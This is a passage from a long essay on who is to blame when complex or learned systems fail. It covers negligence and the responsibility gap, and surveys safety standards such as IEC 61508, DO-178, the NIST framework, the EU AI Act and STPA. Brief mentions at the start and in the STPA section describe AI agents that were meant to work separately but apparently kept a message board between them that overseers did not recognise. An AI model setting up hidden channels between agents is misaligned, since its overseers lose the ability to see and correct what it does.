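Not knowing about a problem is only sometimes an excuse. An engineer who skips a test can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know what it would have revealed. OpenAI's security staff had a good excuse when they removed the agents' message board without recognising what it was, because nobody had told them about the earlier warnings. That excuse wouldn't cover anyone whose job was to pass the warnings on.

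When people say that nobody could have known, they are often right only about the exact failure. Not foreseeing the exact failure is a poor excuse, as it is in negligence law. An engineer has a much better excuse if that kind of failure was unknown and she had good reason to think the system was safe, as in what Downer calls epistemic accidents.

Wulf would reply that engineers do know that some harmful failure is coming. But every driver knows that animals sometimes run into the road, and Davis doesn't think such general knowledge is enough to put a driver at fault. An engineer who knows that something will go wrong isn't therefore to blame for each failure. That knowledge matters more to the earlier decision about whether to release the system at all.

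### Blame for releasing the system

Ross and Athanassoulis compare the lorry driver with someone who plays Russian roulette on an unsuspecting victim, an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. The player doesn't know whether the gun will fire, and is to blame even if it doesn't. Driving also exposes strangers to a risk of death, so they need to explain the difference. They ask whether the goal is worthwhile, whether people accept the risk as routine, and whether those exposed share the risk fairly and how far those exposed are complicit in it. Almost everyone benefits from the roads and accepts some danger in return, whereas only the player benefits from Russian roulette.

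They are most troubled by cases where one party makes the decision and gains from it while another may be harmed. A company that sells diagnostic software to hospitals may seem to be in that position, but patients gain too if the software misses fewer tumours than doctors do. The company can then be justified in selling it, even though it knows the software will miss some. Releasing an untested chatbot to get ahead of a competitor would be harder to justify.

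If blame depends on the decision to impose a risk, two companies that release equally dangerous systems for the same reasons are equally to blame for doing so, even if only one of the systems fails. In practice, people are much angrier with the company whose system fails.

A company can also deserve blame for a decision that would pass Learned Hand's test of carelessness. Ross and Athanassoulis report that Ford estimated the cost of a safer design for its Pinto car at $137 million and the cost of compensating victims at $49.5 million, and kept the existing design. On those figures the precaution cost more than the expected loss, but they consider the decision plainly unethical. (The usual story is somewhat unfair to Ford. The memo containing these figures was about fuel leaks when vehicles of any American make rolled over, and Ford wrote it for a federal regulator.)

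Another excuse for releasing a risky system is that a competitor would have released one anyway. Davis answers that whoever does wrong is at fault for it, even if others were ready to do the same.

### How people escape blame they deserve

In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum worried about cases where somebody is to blame for a harm but nobody answers for it. She followed Joel Feinberg's analysis, on which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting wrongly. She thought computers made it harder to establish both that someone caused a harm and that they acted wrongly.

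Blame for a computer failure can be hard to assign, partly because many people contribute to the system. The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. Investigators found programming errors, a faulty switch, obscure error messages and poor testing. The manufacturer had also left out hardware that would have blocked an overdose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, a programmer or designer is typically at fault in such cases, even though the harm is directly caused by a user who may have done nothing wrong.

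Nissenbaum returned to the subject in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), written with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues. The paper points out that machine learning involves even more people, because a small company may adapt a model that a large one trained on data collected by somebody else. But it treats finding out who is responsible as a technical problem that people can solve.

Nissenbaum also objected to the habit of treating bugs as "natural hazards of any substantial system". Wulf thought that inevitable faults gave engineers a heavier burden, but a software company could use the same idea as an excuse. It would often be a poor one, because large programs will always contain some bugs, but that doesn't mean any particular bug, such as the one behind the CrowdStrike outage, was unavoidable.

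Learned systems make the excuse more plausible, because some of their errors really do come from using statistics. Cooper and colleagues imagine software for detecting skin cancer that its developers expect to be right 94 per cent of the time. The developers can say they expected it to misdiagnose 6 patients in 100, and if it does much worse, they can call the extra errors a bug. They can't easily make both excuses if they publish the expected error rate beforehand. Among 1,000 patients they would expect about 60 errors, give or take about 15, so 100 would be far too many to attribute to chance, and somebody would have to explain them.

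People also blame the computer, especially when it does a job that a person used to do. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. She recommended assuming that someone is accountable for a failure until a careful inquiry shows that nobody was at fault. She also wanted to separate accountability from compensation, since a company can pay a victim without explaining what it did. Under her proposal, people can still argue that nobody could have known, but they have to support that with evidence.

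### Operators who take the blame

People sometimes wrongly blame the operator of an automated system when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little experience of flying by hand at that height, then stalled the plane. They made mistakes, but they had also come to depend on automation that returned control to them just when their speed readings had become unreliable. The backup driver whom prosecutors charged over Uber's fatal crash was in a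 similar position.

If lack of control and foresight can excuse a designer, it can excuse an operator too, and often more easily. The pilots of Flight 447 had a few minutes to think, whereas the designer had months to consider what might go wrong. According to an article on AIhub, operators continually correct a system's mistakes, and other people then credit the AI with the resulting reliability. Counting only the failures that get past the operators therefore underestimates how often the system goes wrong.

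### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of what learning machines do. He holds that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and choosing freely between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine has control as long as it behaves as its manual describes, and so is responsible for the results. If it doesn't behave that way, the manufacturer is responsible. This division of responsibility doesn't work for a machine that changes its own behaviour after it is sold.

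One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that learns to reduce waiting times by trial and error. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but it can't predict what a lift will do on a given afternoon. The system can't learn without making mistakes, so the manufacturer can't remove them all. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

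In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without warning buyers of the dangers, but he treats this as a separate issue. It is separate from blame for the executive's long wait, but it may be more important, because the manufacturer did control whether to sell the lifts and what to tell buyers. He also dismisses statistical predictions because they don't guarantee that a particular lift will work properly. That's true, but a buyer deciding whether to install the lifts mainly needs to know how often they go wrong.

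Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Matthias says they can't fairly be held responsible for the false alarms if the program's limitations are known beforehand. But the designers foresaw the false alarms and chose to accept them, probably rightly, so they have a good justification for what they did and don't need the excuse that they couldn't have known.

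Unlike the lifts, most current language models have fixed parameters by the time they are released. Developers can therefore test the same model that people will use, although they can't foresee every request it will receive.

Matthias has since looked for ways to close the gap. In *From coder to creator* (2009), he proposed criteria for giving machines purely legal responsibility. In 2023, he told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

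### Taking responsibility

Davis rejects seven arguments that technology or organisations can make it impossible to hold engineers responsible. He thinks they all mistakenly assume that the facts of a situation settle who is responsible. People can also take responsibility, as President Truman did when he said "The buck stops here".

The argument from many hands is that so many people contribute to a decision that nobody can tell who is responsible for it. Davis replies that this is mainly a problem for outsiders. A committee member knows how she voted and can take responsibility for the result even if she doesn't know how much difference her vote made.

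The argument from individual ignorance is closest to the excuse at the start of this section. The argument is that engineers on a large project may not understand the whole of it, so they can't foresee what it will do. Davis answers that they have a duty to find out what they need to know, and that real ignorance of the outcome is rare. He accepts that such ignorance frees them from blame, but they still have to account for what happened and work out how to prevent it from happening again.

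In his abstract, Davis also mentions an argument from "blind forces", but it isn't one of the seven he discusses. He mocks the idea in his title, which alludes to an old joke where a thief in a henhouse calls out that there is nobody there but chickens. Davis thinks engineers who blame "technology" or "the organisation" are doing much the same. The closest to it among the seven is the argument from institutional constraint, that employers' budgets and deadlines leave engineers no choice. He replies that engineers can refuse or resign, and that employers hire them to use their judgement.

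Davis's account of what engineers do is a little too favorable. He praises the Therac-25's manufacturer for investigating the accidents and publishing a detailed analysis. But Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found in 1993 that the company at first insisted the machine could not have caused the injuries, and more patients received overdoses before the company found the faults. Davis's argument also depends on engineers belonging to a profession that has taken on these duties. Many people who write software don't belong to one, and he mentions programmers who prefer to call themselves artists.

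Taking responsibility after a failure can't make a blameless person blameworthy. A minister who resigns over a mistake in her department accepts the consequences, but people don't conclude that she made the mistake herself. If people could acquire blame by volunteering for it, a false confession would make an innocent person guilty. Taking responsibility can, however, give someone a duty to explain the failure, compensate the victims and fix the problem. If they then fail to do so, they are to blame for that, just as they would be for breaking a promise.

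Taking responsibility beforehand can also affect blame by changing what a person should have known. A lifeguard who doesn't notice a drowning swimmer is at fault, while a sunbather who doesn't notice may not be, because the lifeguard had agreed to watch. An engineer who accepts the job of looking for unexpected failures has less excuse for missing one. But if no amount of looking would have revealed it, she is still not to blame.

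### Whether there is a gap

Recent philosophers disagree about whether Matthias's gap exists. Trystan Goetze defended a version of it in 2022, arguing that the designers of an autonomous system may not be to blame for the harm it does. He criticises earlier writers for working around this problem instead of solving it. He thinks computing professionals must take responsibility anyway, because they are morally tied to the effects of what they have made. This supports Davis's conclusion without depending on what the profession has agreed to do.

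Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp denied in 2023 that there are any responsibility gaps. They argue that a harm caused by an autonomous machine may be blameless, in which case there is no gap. Otherwise, some blame belongs indirectly to the people who designed, built or regulated the machine. They think the real question is whether the machine's risks are low enough to be morally acceptable.

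Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are right that a harm doesn't need a culprit, as when lightning strikes a house. But their argument doesn't remove the whole problem. If a careless doctor prescribes a fatal dose, the patient's family can blame her and demand an explanation. When a carefully tested program recommends the same dose, there may be nobody to blame, and the family loses that recourse even though nobody has escaped blame they deserve. A developer who accepts Goetze's or Davis's view would at least owe the family an explanation.

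### Looking forward

The philosopher Caroline Whitbeck responded to Wulf at the workshop where he gave his keynote, in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* (2004). She thinks the most important kind of responsibility looks forward. Blame concerns what has already happened, while responsibility for public safety gives engineers a goal and leaves them to work out how to achieve it.

Whitbeck shows how much this responsibility has grown as engineers have learned from accidents. At first they had to make sure a device such as a boiler was safe in its intended use. Later they also had to consider likely accidents and common misuse, such as children playing in clothes dryers. After a DC-10 crashed in 1979 because of shortcuts in maintenance, they had to think about which shortcuts a design might tempt mechanics to take. They also have to consider how a device might interact with others.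 A hospital patient connected to two electrical devices died when a cleaner in the next room plugged in a faulty vacuum cleaner, which sent a current through the ground wire.

So a failure that excuses one generation of engineers may not excuse the next. Whitbeck accepts that this kind of learning may not help with Perrow's normal accidents, because a new safety device is another part that can fail, and that some accidents might be too terrible to learn from. She suggests making systems less complex, quoting a designers' saying that "the best part is no part at all", but adds that this is often beyond the designers' control.

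A language model would be hard to simplify in this way because its abilities depend on a very large number of parameters. Developers can more easily simplify the system around it. If an agent only needs to summarise documents, they can leave out the tools for sending email or running programs, so they don't have to predict how it might misuse them.

### Who could consent

Whitbeck also discusses Michael Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who argued that introducing a new technology is a social experiment and needs the informed consent of the people it affects. She compares this consent to a patient's consent to an experimental treatment meant to help the patient, rather than to a subject's consent to a study whose main purpose is to gain knowledge.

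People can't consent to each of a system's possible failures if nobody can list them. But patients agree to experimental treatments without knowing every side effect, as long as doctors tell them what is known and what isn't. A developer could similarly tell people how often the system has failed in tests, which kinds of failure to expect, and that there may be others. Clicking "I agree" under a long list of terms is not this kind of consent, because hardly anyone reads the terms.

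Consent is much harder to obtain from people who never chose to use the system, such as a pedestrian near a driverless car or a patient whose doctor consults a chatbot. Asking everyone wouldn't work, because even if each of 1,000 residents had only a 1 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all would agree would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

Martin and Schinzinger suggested asking "proxy groups" of people similar to those whom the technology would affect most. Such a group could identify harms that engineers had overlooked, but its members can't give away other people's right to refuse. An elected council has a better claim to decide for a whole town, though it may still impose most of the risk on a minority who voted against it. For a system used all over the world, no council represents everyone exposed. A town could at least begin with a limited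 trial and keep the power to stop it, giving residents some control over risks that nobody could describe to them in advance.

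## What existing standards mean by trustworthy

Engineers and regulators have spent decades working out what a system must do to be called trustworthy or, in a closely related term, "dependable". Their standards differ in how much anyone has to know about a system's possible failures before people start using it.

### Trusted and trustworthy

The National Research Council's *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999) defines a large computer network as trustworthy if it does what people expect of it, and nothing else, despite environmental disruption, mistakes by users and operators, and hostile attacks. The committee shared some of the pessimism of Wulf, who was then the Council's vice chairman. It thought designers could not feasibly anticipate every problem a network would meet in its lifetime. It also complained that every existing way of checking a system unrealistically assumes that designers know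 what "correct" means before they start building.

Applying this definition doesn't require a list of failures, but taken literally it covers every possible error and attack, so no real network would meet it. The committee hoped only for better assurance and didn't claim that anyone could quantify it.

Avižienis and colleagues give two definitions of dependability. The original is the ability to deliver service that people are justified in trusting. The second is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A payroll system that pays staff a day late twice a year might be dependable under the second definition, while a reactor's shutdown system that failed as often would not. Judging whether a system meets this definition requires predicting how often it will fail and how severely, but not how the failures will come about. However, Avižienis and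 colleagues also want buyers to set the acceptable frequency of failures for "specified classes of faults" and a given environment, which would leave no limit for any class of fault that nobody specified.

"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" defines trust as accepted dependence, which may be unthinking or even unwilling. For example, a hospital may depend on a records system because only one company sells a suitable one. The paper suggests measuring trust by how little those who depend on a system do to prepare for its failure. By this measure, a hospital that keeps no paper forms for an outage trusts its software a great deal, even if its staff say they don't. Whether the software deserves that trust depends on evidence about the software. People can also trust software too little, as when a patient refuses a program that misses fewer tumours than her doctor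 does.

### Setting a number

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical tank gets too high. Engineers first identify the hazards and decide how much the safety system has to reduce the risk of each. This gives them one of four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time a rarely used system has to act | Dangerous failures per hour for a system in constant use |
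|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10^−5 to 10^−6 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^−6 to 10^−7 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^−7 to 10^−8 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10^−8 to 10^−9 |

Suppose the pressure gets too high once a year, and the owners will accept a burst tank once in 5,000 years. The safety system can then fail at most once in 5,000 emergencies, which puts it at level 3. That limit covers every reason the valve might not close, including reasons nobody has thought of. But the engineers have to list the hazards that could arise in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, and there is no limit for any hazard they overlook.

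Aircraft regulators use a similar scale. Engineers must show that each failure condition that could destroy an aircraft is "extremely improbable", which in practice means about one occurrence in 10^9 flight hours. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives two derivations of this number. The first assumes that 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10^7 hours altogether, and that each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions per system. If these conditions may cause at most about one accident in the fleet's lifetime, each of the 100 conditions may occur at most about once in 10^9 hours. The second derivation starts from older aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one in 10^7 hours, and dividing that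 rate among 100 failure conditions gives one in 10^9.

Both derivations assume about 100 catastrophic failure conditions. If engineers listed 100 but there were 200, they could meet the target for every listed condition and know nothing about the rest. Fleets have also grown, and Rushby points out that manufacturers now build thousands of some aircraft types. If all 100 conditions occurred at exactly the permitted rate, a fleet that flew 10^9 hours would have about 100 crashes.

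Regulators therefore don't rely on the calculation alone. They also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A*, engineers also had to assume that more failures would follow on the same flight, unless the combination of failures was extremely improbable.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced that guidance, explains why some equipment is exempt from the calculation. An evacuation can have so many causes that nobody can work out how likely a given failure of the emergency lighting is to matter. The FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability tests. Under a separate rule, certain single brake failures may at most double the stopping distance. Manufacturers can meet that rule without analysing all the circumstances in which the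 brakes might fail.

### Careful development instead of a measured rate

Butler and Finelli calculated that testing can't show that software fails only once in 10^9 hours. IEC 61508 applies its numerical limits mainly to hardware, which wears out at rates engineers can measure. For software, it lists development techniques and recommends them more strongly at higher safety integrity levels.

Aviation does much the same. The guidelines DO-178B (1992) and their successor DO-178C divide software into five levels by the harm its failure could do. The level determines which objectives developers must meet, such as reviewing the requirements and tracing each one through to the code and the tests. Rushby counts 66 objectives in DO-178B for level A, where failure could be catastrophic, 65 for level B, 57 for level C and 28 for level D. *Testing or Formal Verification*, by Moy, Ledinot and colleagues,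 describes how manufacturers can now replace some tests with mathematical proof, and reports that this saved money on repeated work.

None of these objectives is a failure rate. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it isn't obvious why more evidence that a program is correct should make it fail less often. He favours an answer that other researchers had proposed earlier. A program is perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long people use it. Experts can't be sure that a program is perfect, but they can judge how likely this is, and their confidence should grow as developers meet more objectives. Since a perfect program never fails,

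P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Suppose a program has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, and an imperfect one would fail once in 10,000 uses. The chance of failure on any one use is then one in 10 million. A program with a 99 per cent chance of being perfect has at least a 99 per cent chance of never failing, even over 10^9 hours. A good record alone can't provide that much confidence. Rushby's *Explaining Certification* gives the example of Airbus's A320 family, which had flown 10^8 hours without a catastrophic software failure. Without other evidence, this record shows only that the failure rate is probably no worse than about one in 10^8 hours.

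The 99 per cent figure is the weak point, because it is an expert's opinion about how well the development work went, and flying without failures can never confirm that the software is perfect. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a comparison of software certified to levels A and B that found no discernible difference in the number of remaining defects, many of which were serious and affected safety.

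The main extra requirement at level A is a type of testing called modified condition/decision coverage. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program opens a valve only when three conditions are all true, testers need four tests, one with all three true and three with a different condition false each time. With ten conditions, they need 11 tests instead of the 1,024 it would take to try every combination. In a survey that the Council also cites, 59 per cent of respondents said this testing rarely revealed errors and 12 per cent said it never did. Rushby gives two other reasons for doing it. It forces developers to write detailed requirements, and it exposes code that no requirement calls for.

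Aviation software had an excellent safety record. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, wrote that nobody had blamed software failure for the loss of an airliner in passenger service. He found this comforting but surprising, because after 22 years there were no public experimental data on whether the DO-178B guidelines worked. He worried that people who don't know why a method works could stop doing the part that matters. The National Research Council's 2007 committee thought much of the credit might belong to the industry's safety culture.

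Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings. The software was doing what its specification required. Boeing had not classed this malfunction as catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Showing that the program met its requirements could not have exposed that mistake. In 2020 Congress passed an aircraft certification law that instructed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them, and the FAA's 2024 guidance follows that instruction.

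### Explicit claims, with evidence

The National Research Council's 2007 committee treated software as "guilty until proven innocent". It called claims of extraordinary dependability unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible, when they rest only on following a process. It proposed relying instead on explicit claims, evidence and expertise.

Developers first state which properties people can rely on, to what degree and under what assumptions. A railway might tolerate a wrong "stop" signal once in 10,000 hours, because it merely delays trains, but a wrong "go" signal only once in 100 million hours. Developers then make a dependability case, an argument from evidence that the system has those properties. They can choose their own methods, so they need enough expertise to choose well. The committee suggests that reviewing the case should cost at most a tenth as much as making it, so that outsiders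 can check it.

Under this approach, developers have to say what must not happen, but don't have to list everything that could cause it. For example, the makers of a radiotherapy machine might claim that its beam never exceeds a certain intensity, and show that a mechanical device (which the Therac-25 lacked) blocks anything stronger. If the device works, it protects patients from every software fault that would make the beam too strong.

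The claim still depends on assumptions about the world outside the software. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy wind. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when both sets of landing gear were compressed, which was meant to show that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft skidded over the wet runway for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on, then ran off the end and hit an embankment. The software met its specification. The committee thinks writing a dependability case might have led someone to question whether an aircraft on the ground always compresses both sets of gear.

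Some assumptions can be checked after release. Suppose a plant's protection system may fail once in 1,000 demands, and its makers expect one failure in a century because they assume ten demands a year. If the plant turns out to need it 100 times a year, they should expect one failure in a decade. The committee would then have the owners take it out of service, or add other protection, until someone has reviewed the case. A written case can also be useless; Rushby notes that an independent review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

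### Making room for unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, accounts for dangers that nobody has identified. It applies to cases where nothing has broken but the design can't handle the situation, or where a driver misuses the system in a foreseeable way. It divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

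Take a car that uses a camera to detect pedestrians and brakes for them automatically:

- Known and not hazardous: a pedestrian uses a marked crossing in daylight, and the car stops.
- Known and hazardous: low sun dazzles the camera. The developers can add radar, or turn the feature off in those conditions and warn the driver.
- Unknown and hazardous: a woman pushes a bicycle across the road far from any crossing. The software keeps changing its mind about what she is, and each time it forgets where she was before, so it never works out that she is about to step in front of the car.
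- Unknown and not hazardous: a man crosses carrying a large bunch of balloons. Nobody has considered this, but the car recognises him anyway.

Developers try to shrink the unknown hazardous area by analysing the design, simulating unusual combinations of conditions and driving on many kinds of road. Once they discover the problem with the bicycle, the scenario is known, and they can fix the software so that the scenario is no longer hazardous or restrict where the car can drive. Before release, they have to argue that the remaining risk from both known and unknown scenarios is acceptable.

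The bicycle example is close to what American investigators found after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing, although any driver knows that they do. "Unknown" in this standard therefore means unknown to the developers, which includes both new hazards and hazards they could have learned about by asking the right person.

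Developers can estimate how often unknown scenarios will turn up, even though they can't count them. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a method that biologists use to estimate how many of the next animals they catch will belong to new species. Suppose a test fleet records 2,000 near misses, and ten of them have causes that appeared only once. Then about 10 in 2,000, or 0.5 per cent, of future near misses will have a cause the fleet has not yet encountered. If there is one near miss every 100 miles, a new cause should appear about every 20,000 miles. This estimate assumes that the cars keep driving in the same conditions, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new causes will be.

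### The NIST framework

The best-known American guidance for AI in general is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. According to NIST, trustworthy AI is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. Validity and reliability are the basis for the others, because a system that gives wrong answers isn't trustworthy even if it explains them well.

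NIST's definition of safety covers only "defined conditions", so a failure in conditions nobody defined would not count against a system. But under its framework, organisations should also look for unanticipated risks, have procedures for responding when a previously unknown risk appears, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend. They can do all of this without knowing what the risk will be.

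The NIST framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark. NIST acknowledges that experts don't agree on how to measure trustworthiness, and asks organisations to record the risks they can't measure. In July 2025 the White House recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which wouldn't make trustworthiness easier to measure.

### The European Union's AI Act

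The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 9 requires them to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" that a system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when used as intended. They must also assess the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. They must test the system against measures and probability thresholds set in advance, but the Act doesn't specify the thresholds.

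So Article 9 presupposes that providers can list many risks in advance. How long the list must be depends on how broadly one describes a risk, as it does in negligence cases. A provider of recruitment software can foresee that the software might learn to judge applicants by something irrelevant, but probably can't foresee that it will prefer CVs saved in a particular file format. Article 9 also requires providers to assess other risks that show up in data collected after release.

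Article 15 of the EU AI Act says high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, and must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It also names several known types of security attack, such as tampering with training data.

No provider had to comply with either article in late 2026. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, and a year later to AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical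 standards meant to detail the duties were not ready.

### Conflicts and measurement

Improving one characteristic on these lists can make another worse. The 1999 committee gave the example of keeping several copies of data, which makes a service more reliable but gives attackers more places to break in. Avižienis and colleagues point out that availability can conflict with safety. A driverless car that stops whenever it is unsure will be safer in some ways, but available less often.

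Article 15 requires both accuracy and robustness, which can conflict too. In 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained an image classifier to resist tiny changes designed to fool it. Its accuracy on images altered in this way rose from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. Later methods have reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary images but have not eliminated it.

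Measures of fairness can conflict as a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a program predicts which defendants will reoffend. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 will reoffend, and in another group of 1,000, 200 will. The program flags 70 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 70 per cent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it correctly flags 350 people and wrongly flags 150 of the 500 who won't reoffend, or 30 per cent. In the second it correctly flags 140 and wrongly flags 60 of the 800 who won't, or 7.5 per cent. People who won't reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an imperfect program can't equalise all three measures when the groups reoffend at different rates, so somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters most.

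Tests of these characteristics may also fail to measure what people want to know. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that many tests of AI safety correlate strongly with tests of general ability, so a model can score better on them just by being more capable. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only 16 per cent used statistical methods to compare the models' results.

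Security certificates had a similar problem long before language models. Evaluators under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, check a product's security features, such as its password controls. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars having Windows 2000 evaluated at the highest level that commercial products usually sought. For its successor, Windows Server 2003, it concentrated on finding likely attacks and mistakes in the code. According to the National Research Council, whose committee included a member from Microsoft, the newer system had about half the rate of critical security flaws when it had not yet been evaluated, so a customer who chose by the certificate at that time would have bought the less secure system.

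## Trustworthiness criteria for systems whose failures cannot be listed

Engineers wrote most of these standards for systems that somebody can specify, but a learned system seldom has a complete specification. Suppose a hospital wants a program to advise doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as an excellent doctor would. Nobody can write that advice down as a rule for every patient, so the developers train the program to choose treatments by something they can measure, such as whether patients in old records who received them were still alive after 90 days. The program might learn to recommend whatever doctors used to give their less sick patients, because those patients usually lived. It would then meet the developers' target without giving the advice the hospital wanted, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it had failed.

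*Mind the Gaps* (Simon Burton and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the behaviour people intend and the behaviour they have specified. It attributes the gap to the complexity of a system's surroundings, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. The transfer matters because people fill in a lot that rules leave out. The law can tell a driver to take due care, and she knows roughly what that means near a school, but the maker of a driverless car has to turn "due care" into speeds and distances.

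People can usually specify part of what they want, though. Nobody can define a good email, but a hospital can require that its software never send a patient's records to a stranger.

### Working backwards from losses

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who helped investigate the Therac-25, developed a method that starts from the outcomes people refuse to accept. It is called STPA, for System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Suppose a program controls a pump that gives a patient a strong painkiller after surgery:

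1. The analysts name the loss, which is that the patient dies or is badly hurt. They then name the hazard that leads to it, which is that the drug enters her blood faster than she can tolerate. This gives them a constraint: the pump must never exceed a safe rate for this patient.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. The nurse sets up the program, the program controls the pump, and a sensor on the patient's finger reports her oxygen level to the program.
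3. They consider how each command could be unsafe. A command may be missing when someone needs it, present when it shouldn't be, badly timed, or too long or short. "Slow down" is unsafe if it comes ten minutes after the patient's breathing weakens.
4. They look for reasons why this could happen. The sensor may have slipped off, leaving the program to rely on an old reading, or the nurse may have typed 80 kilograms for a child who weighs 8.

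The analysts don't need to know how the program chooses a rate, because a mechanical limit on the pump, like the safety hardware that the Therac-25 lacked, works whichever fault makes the program choose too high a rate. They do need a complete list of losses and an accurate diagram. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, so a diagram of the intended design would have had no line between them, and analysts using it might never have considered what information could pass between the agents.

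In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) rejects the idea that emergent behaviour is unpredictable. She points out that people can predict gridlock from the number of lanes, the time of day and how many drivers want to travel. She writes that in 40 years she has hardly ever found an accident that couldn't be explained by known processes. The exceptions were a few that nobody had investigated properly, and some old ones that involved physics nobody understood at the time. Engineers could reduce even the old ones, as they did by fitting relief valves to steam boilers before anyone had worked out thermodynamics.

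Most of this is evidence that people can explain accidents afterwards, which is much easier than predicting them. Leveson also says that accidents usually involve "unknown unknowns". This seems to conflict with her claim that engineers can usually predict emergent behaviour, unless she means that they can predict the kind of accident but not the path to it. Better evidence comes from the handbook on STPA that she wrote with John Thomas in 2018. They report that in some comparisons with older methods, analysts studied a system without being told that it had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. Those analysts did not have hindsight, although the report comes from people who promote the method.

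Her argument also relies on the claim that people who design a safety-critical system know the principles on which it works, since otherwise they couldn't have built it. That isn't true of language models, because developers have built them without knowing how they produce most of their answers. Developers do know what they have connected a model to, so STPA is most useful for deciding which tools the model may use and who can stop it.

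### A simple controller in reserve

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers use a complex controller they can't verify. They add a simple, verifiable controller and a switch that hands control to it before the complex one can do irreversible damage. Sha cited the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated normal flight controls and a second controller based on the well-understood control rules of the older 747.

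The difficulty is deciding when to switch. Take a driverless car whose simple controller does nothing but brake. At a speed of *v* metres a second, brakes that remove *a* metres a second of speed every second will stop the car in

*v*² / (2*a*)

metres. If *v* is 20 and *a* is 8, that is 25 metres. Suppose the switch checks the situation ten times a second, and the worst thing the complex controller can do is accelerate by 4 metres a second every second. Before the next check, the car could travel 2 metres and speed up to 20.4 metres a second, from which it would need 26 metres to stop. So the switch has to take over whenever a stationary obstacle is less than about 28 metres ahead.

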